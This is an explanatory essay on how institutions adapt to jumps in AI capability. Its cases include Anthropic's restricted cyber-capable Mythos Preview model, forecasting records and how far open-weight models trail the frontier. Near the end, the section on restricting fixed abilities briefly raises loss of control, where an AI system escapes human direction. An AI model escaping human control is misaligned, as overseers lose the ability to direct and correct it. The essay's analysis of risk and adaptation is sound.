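# How people, organisations and governments adapt to sudden gains in AI capability

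## Background: capability, spread and adaptation

When AI models gain a new ability, people, organisations and governments adapt by changing laws, working routines and skills so that the ability does less harm or more good. Models can gain important abilities within weeks, but adaptation usually takes months or years.

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company judged it too dangerous for general release, and its *Project Glasswing* (2026) set out a restricted programme that let eleven partners and more than 40 other organisations use the model to repair important software. On the same day, the US Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called Wall Street leaders to an urgent meeting about the risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent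 Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Banks, regulators and programmers had to decide within days what to do first.

Mythos Preview was a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI models at the time. A capability jump is a gain in the best models' abilities that is much larger than expected from the earlier trend for that period. Jumps are the hardest to adapt to, though institutions that adapt slowly enough can also fall behind steady progress.

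### What current models can do

An AI model is a program that gets its abilities from training on large amounts of data. Most people know these models as chatbots, which answer questions and leave the person to decide what to do with the answers. Frontier models also work as agents, which take a goal from the user and carry out many steps on their own, using tools such as a web browser or a company's files, before returning finished work. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found in February that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. That figure is already out of date. In November the evaluation group METR, in "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to ...", put the time horizon of public models at up to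 27 hours on new, harder tasks. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. This is a looser standard than "reliably", so the two figures are not directly comparable. In mathematics, models went from gold-medal scores on olympiad problems in 2025 to proofs of long-open conjectures in 2026.

These abilities are uneven, or "jagged", as Bengio and colleagues call them. The systems of early 2026 answered expert-level science questions but had trouble counting objects in a picture or recovering from a basic error in a long piece of work. Use is uneven too. By that report's count, at least 700 million people a week were using leading AI systems, including more than half the population in some countries but probably under 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. More than a billion people now use AI, and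 many of them only chat with it. *Stop prompting, start delegating* (Ni, 2026) reports that at a banking conference in June 2026, Anthropic's head of banking described a future in which agents work autonomously alongside employees. The speaker had a commercial interest in that future, but delegating does differ from prompting. A clerk who asks a chatbot to polish a letter keeps much the same job, while a bank that hands a whole process to an agent has to decide which records the agent may access, who checks the result and who is responsible for mistakes. Much of the capability overhang, the gap between what existing models can do and what people currently use them for, comes from unsettled questions like these.

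### Four things that move at different speeds

News reports that "AI can now do this" often treat four separate events as one: a capability exists, it becomes available, people adopt it, and institutions adjust. The motor car is a familiar example of all four.

A capability exists once at least one model can do the task, even if outsiders know nothing about it. The date of an announcement is later than the date the capability first existed. Many of Anthropic's partners had already been using Mythos Preview for several weeks when the company announced it.

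A capability becomes available when people other than its developer can use it. The degree of availability varies. A developer may admit a few chosen partners, sell access to any customer, or publish the model's trained parameters, which makes it an open-weight model that anyone with suitable hardware can run. Diffusion is the spread of a capability from its first developer to many users. Even important institutions may not get early access. *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve lacked access to the model for at least three months after warning banks about it.

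Adoption means using a technology regularly and making the changes in work that this requires. A law firm that buys every employee an AI subscription but goes on working exactly as before has barely adopted AI.

Institutions adjust by changing their rules or practices. For cars, that meant speed limits, driving tests, insurance and pedestrian crossings. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) uses road safety as an example of adaptation. Pedestrian collisions in the United Kingdom rose and later fell, and speed limits, safety campaigns and more careful pedestrians all helped reduce deaths. The paper defines adaptation as whatever reduces the expected harm while AI capabilities and their spread stay fixed. Climate policy similarly distinguishes cutting emissions, which acts on the source, from adaptation, such as building a sea wall. The paper concentrates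 on harm but notes that adaptation also includes seizing benefits, and the word has that wider sense here.

The four do not always come in this order. By 20 May 2026, six weeks after the announcement, the Federal Reserve and another US bank regulator were pausing some cyber examinations of the largest banks to give them time to strengthen their systems, according to *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock* (Noonan, Johnson and colleagues, 2026). So one institution adjusted before it had the model itself. The step was also easy, because it suspended a duty rather than creating one. Lasting changes were further off. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said on 1 May that officials would "continue to consider effective supervisory approaches", according to GARP (2026), an association of risk managers.

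People often find slow adoption of AI reassuring, and it is a reasonable basis for hoping that jobs and working methods will change gradually. It is a much weaker reassurance about misuse, because a criminal group needs only access to the technology and a little skill, and can act while the average company is still running a pilot project. The speed of adoption that matters therefore depends on the harm, and an average over all users can hide how quickly the relevant group is moving.

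### Older ideas about the gap

Scholars described the gap between new technology and the institutions around it long before AI. Its best-known name, cultural lag, comes from the sociologist William Ogburn, who used it in 1922. He argued that the parts of a culture depend on one another but change at different rates. In modern times, the material part (machines, buildings, raw materials) tends to change first. The "adaptive culture", his term for the customs, laws and institutions through which people live with material things, changes later, and in the meantime the two fit badly. According to the Society for the History of Technology's summary, his wider scheme already distinguished between invention, diffusion and adjustment.

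Ogburn tried to measure the delay, first in American forestry. Cutting down trees freely suited everyone while settlers were few and trees plentiful. Railways, industry and a larger population had changed that by the decades after the Civil War, but he found no real conservation policy before 1904, and he put the lag at a quarter of a century or more. He also looked at industrial accidents, where injured workers originally had to sue their employers for compensation. He cites an Illinois commission that found only 53% of those who received compensation got it within two years. Later laws made payment almost automatic and shifted part of the cost to industry.

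The length of a cultural lag depends on a judgement about when a change should have happened. Ogburn admitted that he could not say exactly when a conservation law should have passed, though the year it did pass is easy to look up. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* records that critics attacked the idea as subjective, and argues that it lasted because it was useful to social scientists who wanted to take sides while appearing impartial. Osborne, in *Cultural Lag Does Not Exist*, rejects it as scientifically and theoretically unsound, partly because it assumes that a culture is an integrated whole and that change moves towards improvement. The criticism also applies to AI, since a school that bans chatbots may be behind the times or may have adapted in a way that enthusiasts dislike.

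Institutional lag is the time between a change in what AI can do and the matching change in an institution's rules or practice. Someone has to decide what counts as matching, but others can then dispute that decision. The length of a delay does not by itself prove that the eventual change was wise.

Ogburn thought a society might adjust in advance, but only with an unusual amount of planning and prediction. In 1980 David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, explained why such planning so often fails, a problem known as the dilemma of control, or Collingridge dilemma. To prevent a technology's harms, people must know about them while they can still change the technology. Early on, they can change it but know too little to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, Collingridge wrote, "control has become costly and slow", because factories, habits and other technologies have developed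 around the original design.

Much of Collingridge's work concerns remedies for the dilemma, which he did not regard as hopeless. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that later writers constantly cite the dilemma but engage little with the rest of his work. Collingridge wanted decision-makers to keep several technical options open and to prefer choices they could easily correct if they proved mistaken. A system of many small units is easier to change than one that depends on a few large plants with specialised, expensive infrastructure.

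Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem for AI, which they call the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data leave society exposed. In the case announced in April, Anthropic partly avoided the dilemma because its own tests revealed a danger while it alone still controlled access to the model. Collingridge thought this combination of early knowledge and early control was uncommon. But Anthropic controlled only its own model, and it expected similar capabilities to spread before long, possibly to developers less committed to safety.

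The third idea comes from law. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, Marchant (2011) argued that technologies were developing ever faster while legal oversight was, if anything, slowing down, with legislatures gridlocked, regulation ossified and courts notoriously slow. Some problems then fall under obsolete rules and others under no meaningful oversight. This mismatch is called the pacing problem, which is also the subtitle of *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, a volume edited by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011).

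Andrew Askland's introduction to that volume retells one of Marchant's examples. The US Congress tied certain clean-air requirements to a particular ozone standard and made no allowance for a change in the standard, even though the same statute obliged the Environmental Protection Agency to update it periodically. Congress had legislated as if scientific knowledge would not change. Marchant's suggested remedies include faster rule-making, compulsory periodic reviews, rules that state principles instead of technical details, and sunset clauses, under which a law lapses unless legislators renew it.

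Not everyone would agree that law should keep up with technology. People rely on law partly because it is predictable, and it would become less so if legislatures rewrote statutes with every new model. Askland considers a compromise in which lawmakers mostly leave a technology alone until it approaches practical use. He objects that officials who start learning late will delay useful products as well as harmful ones, and that by then, as Collingridge also argued, the design may be locked in. This objection is persuasive for a technology with a long development period, but less so for an ability that developers discover only when they test a finished model.

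### How much time there is, and how much it takes

Anthropic said that defending the world's digital infrastructure might take years, while frontier models were likely to advance substantially within months. On the day of the announcement, the programmer Simon Willison argued for restricting access to give the software industry time to prepare (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). Whether that time is enough depends on the answers to two questions.

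Adaptation depends partly on how much time is available. For a dangerous capability, this is the time between when people learn that it is coming and when it is widely available, which the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the adaptation buffer. Good forecasts lengthen the buffer by warning people earlier. It is also longer when access is restricted or when imitating the capability is slow and expensive, because the capability then takes longer to spread.

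The other is how much time is needed, which depends partly on the task. A programmer can sometimes fix a single flaw in an afternoon, while a government may need years to replace an old computer system. The time needed also depends on a society's capacity to adapt, which Bernardi and colleagues call resilience. As used here, resilience includes the ability to absorb a shock and recover.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts foresee a capability six months before the first model has it, and anyone can download an equivalent nine months after that. This leaves a buffer of fifteen months. If a protective rule takes two years from first draft to enforcement, people are exposed for nine months even if drafting starts as soon as experts foresee the capability. Officials could close this gap by writing the rule faster or adopting a cruder stopgap. Developers could also hold the capability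 back for nine more months, but much of the harm from that delay would fall on people who would have used it for good purposes.

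## How sudden the jumps are, and how much warning forecasts give

In that invented example, experts had six months' notice before the first model gained the dangerous ability. In practice, the amount of notice depends on how well people can measure AI progress, how steady that progress is, and whether anyone believes the forecasts.

### Two measures of progress

A single test is soon of little use for tracking progress, because once models answer nearly every question correctly, the score stops rising even if the models keep improving. The research organisation Epoch AI therefore combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index gives each AI model an ability θ and each test a difficulty b and a slope a, which reflects how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. The predicted share of correct answers is 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), so a model whose ability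 equals a test's difficulty is predicted to get half the answers right. The index can compare models from different years even if no single test suits them all, because some models have taken both easier and harder tests. The scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

The best score among older models rose by about 6 points a year. The pace increased to 14 points after September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In November 2026 the organisation's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. That was about 11.5 points above the June record of 162.5, twice the rise the trend would have produced in those five months. Recent scores have a margin of error of roughly three points either way.

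The other measure is the time horizon. METR estimates it by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, setting models the same tasks and fitting a curve to the models' successes and failures. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that horizons on largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold a year. The best horizon has risen from about an hour in March 2025 to up to 27 hours now. An analysis from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, had already reported the tenfold rate, up from about threefold before 2024. It forecast that the rate would slow in 2026 or 2027, but it had not slowed by November.

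METR's estimate of the doubling time is more reliable than its estimate of any one model's time horizon. Its analysis treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although some tasks had few successful human attempts or none. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for that uncertainty and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Long tasks are also scarce, which adds to the uncertainty about long horizons. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

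Both measures rely heavily on work that a computer can mark. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress on three of four measures sped up when reasoning models arrived, with these models improving two to three times as fast as their predecessors. Those three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where developers can check answers automatically and so train models on the results. The fourth, which allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had little early data. METR has also begun to test judgement. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

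The measures therefore give better warning in some fields than in others. An attack on software either works or fails, so progress on checkable tasks is good evidence of progress at hacking. It is much weaker evidence about when a model could run a department.

### The Mythos Preview jump

Anthropic calculates its own version of the capabilities index from public and internal tests. Its models' scores rose along a nearly straight line until Claude Mythos Preview, the model whose skill at breaking into software caused the alarm of April 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Anthropic fitted one line to its models up to Opus 4.6 and another from Opus 4.6 onward, and that the slope rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year. The article estimated the scores from Anthropic's graph at about 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview. The two models are two months apart, and an eight-point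 gain would have taken about six months on the earlier trend.

These figures do not quite agree. Two months at 67.4 points a year would give about 11 points, which matches the "over eight months" in the title, and the article's author suspects an error in reading the graph. A more serious problem is that the steep line is based on hardly any data apart from Mythos Preview itself. When Anthropic moved the break back to Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the slope after the break fell from 67.4 to 28.8 points a year. The two-month interval is also partly an accident of timing, since Anthropic had the model for some time before announcing it. The company said it did not know whether the faster pace would continue.

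We also can't simply put 161 on Epoch's scale, because Anthropic's tests are partly private and Epoch's own list up to August has no score for Mythos Preview. The record among public models on Epoch's scale rose without a sudden jump, from 158.6 in March to 161.7 in late April and 162.5 in June. OpenAI's models set the first two of those scores. A leap by one company can be a much smaller step for the frontier as a whole, particularly if its rivals were ahead of it on that measure.

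Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects to this kind of arithmetic altogether, because nobody has shown that eight index points near 155 represent as much improvement as eight points near 130. Converting the gain into months of earlier progress does not avoid the problem, because the earlier trend uses the same scale. The objection weakens any claim about the exact size of the jump but does not affect the ranking of the models.

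Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days after Mythos Preview was announced, returned to the earlier trend, which suggested that Mythos Preview was an outlier. In November, however, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found a lasting acceleration. It estimated that scores on Anthropic's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could still conclude that progress jumped once, at Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at the same rate. The unreleased models in METR's data rule that out.

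The figure of 1.9 is very close to the 1.86 (28.8 divided by 15.5) that Anthropic got in April when it placed the break at Opus 4.5, and far below the factor of 4.3 that drew attention at the time. Progress at Anthropic probably became about twice as fast in late 2025, and Mythos Preview was the first model to make this obvious to outsiders.

### Why steady progress can look sudden

Some jumps come from the way people use models. Suppose an agent has to complete 50 steps in a row and any mistake ruins the job. If it gets each step right with probability p, it finishes the job with probability p⁵⁰.

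| Reliability per step | Chance of completing all 50 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 98% | 36% |
| 99% | 60% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

Raising an agent's success rate per step from 90% to 99% looks like a modest improvement, but it turns an agent that almost never finishes a long task into one that usually does. A company that tried the first agent would reasonably conclude that the technology was useless, and its trial would have given it almost no warning of the second. Someone who tracked the error rate per step would have seen the change coming. Multiplying the per-step success rates together underestimates how often real agents finish, because they can notice and repair some of their mistakes. It also ignores the tendency of errors to cluster in the difficult steps, but the basic pattern holds after correcting for both.

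Test scores can also make progress look more sudden than it was. In early 2026 Opus 4.5 solved fewer than 10% of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a demanding mathematics test. Claude Fable 5, which came out in June, solved 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. If a test's problems are all about equally hard, scores will jump like this, because models become able to solve most of them within a short time. Part of the suddenness was real, however. The two models are 12.5 points apart on Epoch's index, and Anthropic made that gain in six and a half months. At the trend rate, it would have taken almost eleven.

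### Jumps in older technologies

In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), Katja Grace describes how the research group AI Impacts looked for sudden breaks in 37 technological trends, such as the height of buildings, the power of explosives and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. The group measured each advance by how many years the earlier trend would have taken to produce it. Ten events clearly brought more than a century of progress at once, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable in 1858, the atomic bomb in 1945 and the discovery in 1987 of a material that superconducts at much higher temperatures. The researchers mostly chose trends in which they already suspected a break, so such events are rarer than ten in 37.

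By that standard, Mythos Preview was a very small jump, since it brought forward progress on Anthropic's index by only a few months. It still caused an emergency, because AI is improving so quickly that a few months of progress can include a very important ability. Jumps much smaller than a century of progress can therefore cause trouble for institutions.

The earlier cases also show that a large jump need not be a surprise. The promoters of the Atlantic cable raised their money in public, and newspapers reported their failures before they succeeded, so merchants had years to think about what instant messages would mean. The atomic bomb was at least as abrupt, but it was developed in secret, so almost nobody outside the programme could prepare for it. AI is somewhere in between, since anyone can follow the public trend but companies keep their strongest models internal for some time before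 releasing them.

### How well forecasters have done

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened. He found that the general public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) had underestimated progress most. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by his count the two companies passed $100 billion in July. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and Todd suggests that a good rule would have been to expect whatever they predicted for six months ahead to take six to 18 months.

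Todd's own forecasts were bolder than most but still too low. He expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. In January, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, guessed that the best time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. Seven weeks later, after METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecasts for software already felt much too conservative.

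Anyone who predicts fast progress will look accurate in a period of fast progress, so this record does not prove that the boldest forecasters have better methods. Some of them overshot. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes AI taking over AI research during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, checked its measurable predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted, and later raised that figure to about 75%.

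The same group's forecasts during 2026 show how fast the outlook can change. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid 2028. An automated coder is an AI so good that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) hardly changed their dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and said they felt somewhat more confident. Less than three months later, in November's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down substantially. A company would give up a team of the world's best human researchers for such an AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it only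 even odds of arriving before 2029.

They changed their minds mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic, from which they calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive model. A date that moves by more than a year within one autumn is a poor basis for a two-year programme, but planners can prepare for a range of dates. Forecasters have recently erred mostly by expecting AI too late, so the early end of that range needs more attention than it usually gets.

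### METR's report on research at Anthropic

A forecast that extends past trends will fail if AI starts to speed up its own development. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, looking for signs of this. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. They were confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain the acceleration (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). They also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year.

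METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The estimate from index scores has a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic used its right to redact confidential information to remove more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind the 80% figure.

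Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the overall pace of AI progress takes far more than doubling the speed of researchers. Capabilities depend on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If only the methods improve faster, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, research output grows with the square root of labour times compute, so a two- to threefold gain in output with no extra compute requires four to nine times as much labour. After accounting for the easy discoveries researchers have already made, Cotra estimates that about ten times as much labour is needed, close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report. But this conversion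 is far from settled. In April, when staff reported a fourfold speed-up, Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take an effect about ten times larger than that.

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks popular AI charts give a false picture of real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from index scores and METR's data with figures OpenAI and Google have published on how well AI does tasks their own staff give it. At a success rate of 80%, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Naam has little comparable data from Anthropic, so the comparison does not refute METR's finding there. The comparison is still a strong reason to doubt that an AI with a 27-hour horizon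 can do three days of ordinary office work. It is less reassuring about dangerous abilities that need to succeed only once in many attempts.

### Whether a warning leads anyone to act

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that people should not expect an agreed signal that it is time to act. He begins with an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but five of eight groups of three did nothing, even when they began to cough. Each student saw the others looking calm. A fire alarm helps because everyone hears it and knows that the others do too, so nobody feels foolish for getting up.

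Yudkowsky thinks no clear signal will show that human-level AI is close, because experts do not agree on which achievement would count as one. An invention can also seem distant even to the people about to make it. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, but they achieved it two years later.

The events of April 2026 count partly against him. When the Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called the heads of the big banks together, every banker in the room learned that the others had heard the same warning, which is what an alarm does. But this alarm concerned one specific danger. It came from the model's own developer, two powerful officials repeated it, and everyone knew roughly what to do next, which was to find and repair flaws in software. Anthropic's restricted programme also shows that a forecast can lead to action, because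 the company set it up expecting others to have similar models soon.

The broader warning in November had no such effect. Informed people had much the same evidence but disagreed about whether it was cause for alarm. METR's report led Lifland and colleagues to call for a pause or a deliberate slowing of frontier development. News outlets well beyond specialist circles covered it, including AP (2026) on the day of publication. Mowshowitz was surprised only that so many people were surprised, since the companies had been saying much the same for months. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called on the industry to slow down. Two weeks after METR's report, however, Naam was arguing that the forecasts built on such trends were badly wrong.

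One answer to Yudkowsky is to agree on the alarm in advance. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which the company meets when capabilities advance twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In August it reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company was less certain in the private version of that report. Its central estimate was just under two, it called exceeding two plausible, and METR calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already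 crossed the company's early warning threshold. By early November Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, while Cotra read the evidence as showing that it already had.

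## How long a new capability stays scarce

A forecast determines when people can start preparing for a dangerous ability. The time they then have depends on how soon other developers can match it and whether any of them give it away.

### Why a fixed ability is hard to restrict

Helen Toner's term "adaptation buffer" comes from *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), in which she argues against trying to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands indefinitely. She doubts that this would work, though she accepts most of the case for restriction. She agrees that advanced AI could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new biological weapon, that some groups would try, that societies cannot yet reliably stop them, and that a single attack might kill thousands or millions of people.

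Training the best model in the world gets more expensive every year, while matching any fixed level of performance gets cheaper. A government can therefore follow the frontier by watching a handful of companies with huge computing clusters. But a criminal needs only a model that is good enough for the attack. More people can afford such a model each year, so a government has to watch more and more people to keep it from all of them. Toner asks readers to imagine that a nuclear bomb took less uranium every year. Inspectors could begin by guarding large stocks, but their controls would become more invasive and less effective over time. Eventually they would have to investigate anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

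Toner wrote that a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip within a couple of years. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a shorter estimate, from August 2025, that models that fit on consumer graphics chips matched frontier performance within a year. The price of using a given level of skill can fall even faster. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, compared costs on hacking tasks in July 2026. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek's V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, cost $0.28. The comparison uses advertised prices and includes only tasks that both models solved every time, so the saving on harder tasks could be quite different.

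Toner instead proposes building defences during the delay before a capability spreads. Many of these defences, such as stockpiling protective equipment or screening orders for synthetic DNA, do not involve AI.

### The case for nonproliferation

Toner was replying to Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who co-founded the data company Scale AI. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), compares advanced AI to nuclear, chemical and biological technology, and proposes that states keep its most dangerous uses away from terrorists and small pariah states. Governments would track high-end AI chips and stop smuggling, much as they control fissile material. They would also prevent the theft of the most advanced models' parameters. AI companies would detect and block malicious requests, as DNA synthesis firms screen orders for known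 pathogens. The plan requires little trust between rival powers, because all of them have reason to fear terrorists.

This case is most convincing where defences take a long time to build and one successful attack would be a catastrophe. A control that stops most would-be attackers is then valuable even if some get past it. Toner would not dispute this. She supports limited efforts to delay the spread of a capability, and values the existing practice of keeping new frontier models private for months or years before open equivalents appear. She also finds that many people who call for nonproliferation, when pressed, want a delay of a year or two. She objects to restricting access indefinitely, which she takes Hendrycks and colleagues to be proposing.

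She also acknowledges limits to her strategy. If AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil, she does not "particularly like our chances". The buffer may be too short even for a single threat. Someone might also discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

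Her argument also doesn't cover loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human direction. People have long experience of adapting to criminals with better tools, but they have never dealt with machines more capable than themselves. Scarcity also offers little protection, because the first model capable of escaping control could cause harm while only its developer has it.

### Calculating the buffer

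The buffer, B, is the difference between two dates:

B = (date of wide availability) − (date of clear forecast)

Preparation works only if

(delay before starting) + (time needed) < B

Restricting access and getting an earlier warning both lengthen B. Toner praises the trials in which AI companies measure how much their models help people with the steps of making a biological weapon, because these trials can provide such a warning.

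Suppose, using invented figures, that a model with a certain dangerous ability costs $100 million to train at first, and that criminals could build their own once the cost had fallen by a factor of 10,000, to $10,000. If the cost falls by a factor of r each year, this takes log(10,000) / log(r) years, which is 4 years for a tenfold yearly fall and 8.4 years for a threefold one. For a richer group that could spend $1 million, the times shrink to 2 and 4.2 years. The delay therefore depends heavily on which attackers people are worried about.

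Suppose that the defences take four years to build and the government needs a year to get started. If the clear forecast comes only when the first model appears, the five years needed would fit into the 8.4-year buffer but not the 4-year one. A forecast 18 months earlier would lengthen the shorter buffer to 5.5 years, which is enough. Restrictions that delayed wide availability by 18 months would do the same. But the earlier forecast won't help if officials still wait to see the first model, because the delay before starting then grows by the same 18 months.

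This calculation assumes that each attacker has to pay for training. But one company can pay for it and publish the model's parameters, and everyone else then pays only to run the model. If training costs fell tenfold each year, a $100 million training run would still cost about $38 million after five months, far more than most criminals could afford. By then, an open-weight model with the same ability could already be free to download. For current AI, when a capability becomes widely available therefore depends mostly on how far the best open-weight developers trail the frontier and whether they decide to publish their models.

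### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

Researchers measure the lag by counting the months between the release of an open-weight model and that of the earliest closed model (one whose parameters its developer keeps private) that scored at least as high. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) does this with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. In June, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51, which matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The lag therefore measures how long ago closed models first reached the level open models have now, which is only a rough guide to how soon open models will match today's best closed models.

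AISI and Epoch AI have made similar comparisons. *How far behind are open models?* combines 17 tests, eight of which have private questions.

| Who measured it | What they measured | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | about 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | General capability, GLM-5.2 only | 3.4 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various skills, public tests | 4–6 |
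| *How far behind are open models?* | Various skills, private tests | 8–10 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | about 7 |
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 |

The difference between public and private tests is a good reason not to rely on the shortest figures. Developers can train towards a public test, deliberately or not, and a company trying to catch up has a strong incentive to appear to have caught up. The age of a test also matters, because old tests become too easy for newer models. For this reason, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that scored several generations of models, used a different set of tests for each era.

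Within a single field, open models tend to be further behind on long tasks than on short ones. AISI tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and in simulated computer networks. One simulation imitates a company with about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on the short tasks but almost seven on this simulated attack, where it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to carry out a long plan. It regards the simulations as weaker evidence than the short tasks because there are fewer of them.

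The lag also depends on what a developer trains for. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, did well on general tests in July but scored only 32% on a test of building exploits (working attacks that use a software flaw), according to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained the model largely on Claude's answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic blocks advanced requests about attacking software, so those answers would contain few examples of that skill. If so, a safeguard meant for individual users also slows imitation. It cannot stop a developer from teaching hacking directly, as Z.ai did with its next model, GLM-5.3, by letting it practise in controlled environments.

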